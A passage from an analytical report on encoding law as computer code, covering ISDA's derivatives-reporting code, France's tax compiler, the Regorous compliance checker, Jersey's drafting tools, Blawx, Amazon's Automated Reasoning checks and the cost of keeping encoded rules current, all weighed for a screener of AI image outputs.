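Only ISDA has reported these results, which it gathered through interviews with the consultancy Capgemini. The interviews mostly concern firms that had adopted the code, so they probably leave out banks that tried it and gave up. The technical claims are more believable than the reported savings, because regulators in different countries ask for much of the same information about a trade.

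The accuracy figures are acceptance rates, which measure only how often the repository acknowledged a report. One bank had 100% of its reports accepted under Singapore's rules, and another had 98.2% accepted under the EU's. If the working group had misread a rule, every bank could send a wrong report in a valid format and still have it accepted.

Some firms use the code only to check their own systems. They run both on the same trades and investigate any difference, much as Vernie and Grabmair used a solver to find disagreements between encodings. This is a low-risk way to begin because errors in the new code can't affect the official report, which the old system still produces.

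The code doesn't determine which companies, products and jurisdictions a reporting rule covers, so each firm had to write its own logic for that. ISDA has since invited proposals for a tool to do this, according to its *Digital Regulatory Reporting (DRR)*. A poster screener has the same problem when it has to choose which country's law applies, and it has much less information about its users than a bank has about its trades.

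### Thirty years of French tax code

France has one of the longest records of running tax law as a program. Its tax office calculates income tax with an algorithm written in a language the office designed in 1990. In *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020) found that the algorithm was becoming increasingly hard to maintain. Programmers were relying on workarounds, some handwritten in C, to keep up with changes in the law.

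The researchers worked out the rules of the old language from the existing system and built Mlang, a new compiler for it (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). They removed the need for the workarounds in C and checked their results against the tax office's private tests. In 2020 the tax office was officially moving its production system to Mlang. This account comes from the developers, but the tests belonged to the tax office, so it carries more weight than a demonstration on cases the developers chose.

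Catala, the language for statutes described earlier, is a separate project. *Catala* (2021) reports encodings of French family benefits and complex sections of the US tax code, along with a proof that the method of translating Catala into ordinary code is correct. The proof gives a company using Catala less reason to worry about errors in that translation, but a lawyer would still need to check whether the Catala program matched the statute. These encodings were research work, whereas Mlang was being prepared for use in a national tax system.

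The French experience suggests that a company should consider its choice of programming language as carefully as the law it encodes. Section 86a may remain in force after several programming languages have fallen out of use. If only two employees understand the company's language and both leave, the company will struggle to update its rules when the law is amended.

### Checking how a company handles complaints

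The Australian consumer code for telephone companies, on which Horner and colleagues tested language models, had already served as a trial for an earlier compliance checker called Regorous. Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, explains how it works. Regorous checks a company's procedure before anybody uses it:

1. An analyst draws the procedure as a chart of tasks.
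2. The analyst notes what each task changes, for example that the customer has received an acknowledgement.
3. The program works through every possible path in the chart.
4. At each step, it compares the situation with the duties that apply at that point.

The duties differ in how somebody can break them. If a duty to bring about q applies from step n to step m, then

```
deadline duty:    broken if q is true at none of the steps from n to m
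continuing duty:  broken if q is false at any of the steps from n to m
```

Under the 2012 version of the code, a company had two working days to acknowledge a complaint that arrived by email, which is a deadline duty. It also could not pursue a disputed bill while it knew that the complaint was unresolved and under investigation, which is a continuing duty. Here is an invented procedure:

| Step | Has the company acknowledged the complaint? | Is it leaving the disputed bill alone? |
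|---|---|---|
| 1. An email complaint arrives | No | Yes |
| 2. Staff investigate | No | Yes |
| 3. A billing system sends the debt to a collector | No | **No** |
| 4. Staff recall the debt and acknowledge the complaint | Yes | Yes |

If step 4 falls within the two days, the company has met its deadline. But it broke the continuing duty at step 3, and recalling the debt doesn't undo that. If the two days ran out after step 3, the company has also missed the deadline and still has to acknowledge the complaint.

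People encoded the complaints section by hand and tested it with an industry partner in May and June 2012. They found several areas where the company's procedures did not comply. *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (López and Hildebrandt, 2024) says six procedures were checked. The results come only from the developer, but finding real faults in a working company's procedures is a better test than most such tools get.

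López and Hildebrandt reviewed 46 studies of similar tools, found in a search that ended in September 2017. Most described prototypes and did not involve the lawyers or compliance staff who would use the tools. Most also ignored changes in the law, so they offer little evidence about upkeep. A more successful example is DCR, a set of tools that came out of López and Hildebrandt's own project. They report that Danish government organisations now use these tools widely, though a company that grew out of the project sells them.

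A company could use the Regorous method on the screener itself. Its engineers would map the paths from request to delivery and check, for instance, that none of them delivers a deferred image before a reviewer has seen it. The facts would come from the system's design, so nobody would have to interpret an image.

### Jersey writes for computers from the start

Jersey, a self-governing island in the English Channel, has tried to make laws easier to encode while drafters are still writing them. The *Computer-Readable Legislation Project* (2026), from Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office, describes a tool that uses L4, the language in which Gorissen would encode rules for a screener. A drafter restates a provision in if-then form, a small program translates that into L4, and a website draws a map of the conditions. The drafter or a policy officer can then click on each condition to mark it as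 met or not met, and see whether the provision applies.

Drafters can't use the public version on real bills because the drafts are confidential. They do use another of the project's tools, which marks every defined term in a draft and shows its definition in a pop-up, including definitions from other laws that a reader might not know about. Policy officers have liked the tool.

The project also improved drafting in ways that don't require the finished law to run on a computer. While training a Google AI system to find criminal offences in Jersey's laws, the team noticed poor habits in how drafters had written those offences, and has since changed those habits. The office now has guidance on matters such as when to use "must" and "may", and on checking what happens if somebody breaches a duty.

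The project had its own funding from 2023 through the first half of 2025 and continues as part of the office's ordinary work, with help from volunteers. It aims to help people understand the law rather than to automate decisions. It also concentrates on new laws and doesn't cover existing ones, whereas a company that has to apply section 86a is dealing with an existing law.

A language model that generates the most probable text can still be right nearly all the time, and GPT-5 followed the governing law in every version of the accident case. Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office is therefore too sweeping when it argues that this way of generating text will keep language models unreliable on their own for working out how a law applies to given facts. The office also worries that chatbots struggle to find definitions and follow cross-references, but its own tools could help with that.

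### Navigable rivers and food benefits

In Canada, a lawyer who writes code and a government legislative drafter encoded one definition with a free tool called Blawx. Perron and Logie (2024), in *Rules as Code vs. ChatGPT*, chose "navigable water" because it looked simple. Leaving aside a section that excludes some waters, the definition is roughly

```
navigable = vessel_use ∧ (public_access
                          ∨ two_or_more_owners
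                          ∨ government_is_only_owner)
```

The owners are the people who own the banks. The term vessel_use means that vessels use the water, or are reasonably likely to, for trade, for recreation, or for travel by Indigenous peoples exercising their constitutional rights. Perron and Logie had to read the English and French texts together because both are official. They wrote several versions of the program, with comments from other lawyers. They didn't try to define "reasonable likelihood", which the program takes as a fact supplied by somebody else.

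Blawx gave accurate answers, while ChatGPT made significant errors. Combining the two produced accurate answers in plain language. But Perron and Logie both encoded the definition and judged the results, so Blawx's answers were bound to match their reading of it. The comparison shows that ChatGPT's answers in 2024 didn't match that reading, which is weak evidence about current models. The account of the encoding work is more useful, because it shows how much a lawyer has to decide about one apparently simple definition.

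*AI-Powered Rules as Code*, by researchers at Georgetown University's Digital Benefits Network, reports experiments with two much larger programmes, American food assistance and Medicaid (the public health insurance for people on low incomes). In one experiment, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and GPT-4o about eligibility and graded the answers from 1 to 5. When they asked for all the criteria at once, the answers averaged 4.5 for relevance but 2.0 for completeness. Answers about a single criterion scored 3.1 for completeness.

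An answer that leaves out conditions would mislead a reviewer, because everything in it looks relevant and nothing shows that conditions are missing. The scores are rough, since the two people who graded the answers weren't experts in the states' policies and the models are from 2024. They still support asking a model about each condition separately, as several of the systems for German speech offences did.

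One of the officials who maintain benefits systems also told the Georgetown team that updating the code of old systems was "a scramble". In March 2025 no American government agency published its eligibility code, so other agencies couldn't reuse or check it.

### What Amazon's service costs to run

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks come closest to a screener for AI outputs, because they accept ordinary text. The service became generally available in August 2025, initially in six American and European regions, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). An and colleagues list uses in education, financial AI agents and logistics. Only Amazon has reported the running costs.

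Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average and needs three calls to a language model. If each check took 10 seconds, a company checking a million answers a day would have about 116 checks running at any moment and would pay for three million model calls a day. Customers who have just typed a question may not want to wait another 10 seconds for the answer. The delay matters less for a written reply to a complaint, or for an image that already takes a while to generate.

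People also have to review the encoding, which took several person-hours for the airline's refund policy. When An and colleagues ran the automatic translation on a 274-page document, it produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. A reviewer who spent one minute on each rule would need about 24 hours, and would still have to check how the rules interact. The company can reuse the result for every later check, so the review is easier to justify for a policy that lasts for years than for one that changes weekly.

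### Database fields and free text

The systems described here get their facts in very different ways.

| System | What it receives | Who or what prepares the facts |
|---|---|---|
| British pilots | Synthetic figures on loans and capital | The firms |
| ISDA's reporting code | Trade records | Each bank, in a common format |
| French income tax | Tax returns | The taxpayer |
| Regorous | A chart of a company's procedure | An analyst |
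| Blawx | Facts about a body of water | The user |
| Amazon's service | A question and a chatbot's answer | Three language models |

In every row except the last, most of the facts come from people or existing records before the program starts. A trade record, for example, already lists the currency and date, while a screener would have to determine whether a picture of a swastika is art. ISDA's acceptance rates and the French tax office's tests therefore don't predict how well a screener would handle posters.

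Even structured data takes a lot of work. The British team found that firms often use several names for the same item, and that some rely on a few key people to know what their data mean. Ten mortgage reports contained 860 definitions of data points. In six weeks, the team built a model that described the same reports with 160 definitions, though no firm had tested it in live use. PA Consulting advises starting with a dictionary, which is consistent with the results from the Dutch permits and the Australian code, where choosing terms mattered more than writing rules.

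The accuracy figures apply better to outputs about a customer's own records. If an airline's chatbot tells a passenger that a refund is due, the screener can take the flight, fare and cancellation from the booking system, so a language model only has to identify what the chatbot promised. That is much closer to ISDA's task than deciding whether a cartoon obviously opposes Nazism, and a company could most sensibly try a solver on these outputs first.

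A company can also collect some facts through set questions, for example by asking anyone who requests a banned symbol to choose a purpose from a list, such as teaching or news reporting. Users can lie, as taxpayers can, but a tax office can ask for receipts and impose penalties, while a company running an image generator has little more than the user's word to rely on.

### Keeping the rules up to date

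Upkeep costs more than a company might expect from a successful trial. The large British lenders spent £700,000 a year on changes to their mortgage reporting and £450,000 on routine work, so changes took up about 60% of the budget. If a company screens outputs in fifty countries, each country changes one relevant law a year, and each change takes three days to encode, review and test, upkeep takes 150 working days a year. That is most of one person's time, not counting the work of adding new countries.

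An LLM judge would remove only some of this work. Somebody still has to notice the amendment, decide what it means and put the new text in the prompt. The company also has to test the judge again, since LLM judges don't always follow the rules in their prompts.

Compliance systems also have to handle the dates on which laws change. New rules for derivatives reports took effect in the EU on 29 April 2024, in Britain on 30 September, and in Australia and Singapore on 21 October, so a bank active in all four places had to change its reports on three different days. Large banks told the British team that a change for one regulator made them retest their reports to all the others. A company can limit this retesting by keeping its German and French rules in separate modules, though a change to a shared definition would still affect both.

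Firms that adopted ISDA's code ran it alongside their old systems before switching, and a screener can do the same with a new version of its rules. For a week, the old version would decide which posters to block while the new one ran in the background. A lawyer would review only the posters on which the two differed. If the amendment concerned teaching but the new version also changed the verdict on news photographs, someone probably made a mistake.

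### Who should pay for the interpretation

Sharing an interpretation saves money because lawyers at twenty banks don't all have to work through the same rule. Platforms could share an encoding of section 86a in the same way, along with test cases from the courts. Platforms using the same reading of the statute could still choose how cautious to be. One could block every doubtful poster, while another could send them to a lawyer.

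The British team thought regulators were best placed to write the code, because they can correct a rule's wording before publication if encoding it reveals a problem. A private group that finds an ambiguity in section 86a can only choose a reading and wait for a court to settle it.

A shared encoding can also spread a mistake to every platform that uses it, and comparing results with competitors would not reveal the mistake. The banks that adopt ISDA's code have their own legal and compliance staff review the shared interpretations for points they disagree with. A platform that joined such a group would still need a lawyer who knew German law well enough to challenge the group's interpretations.
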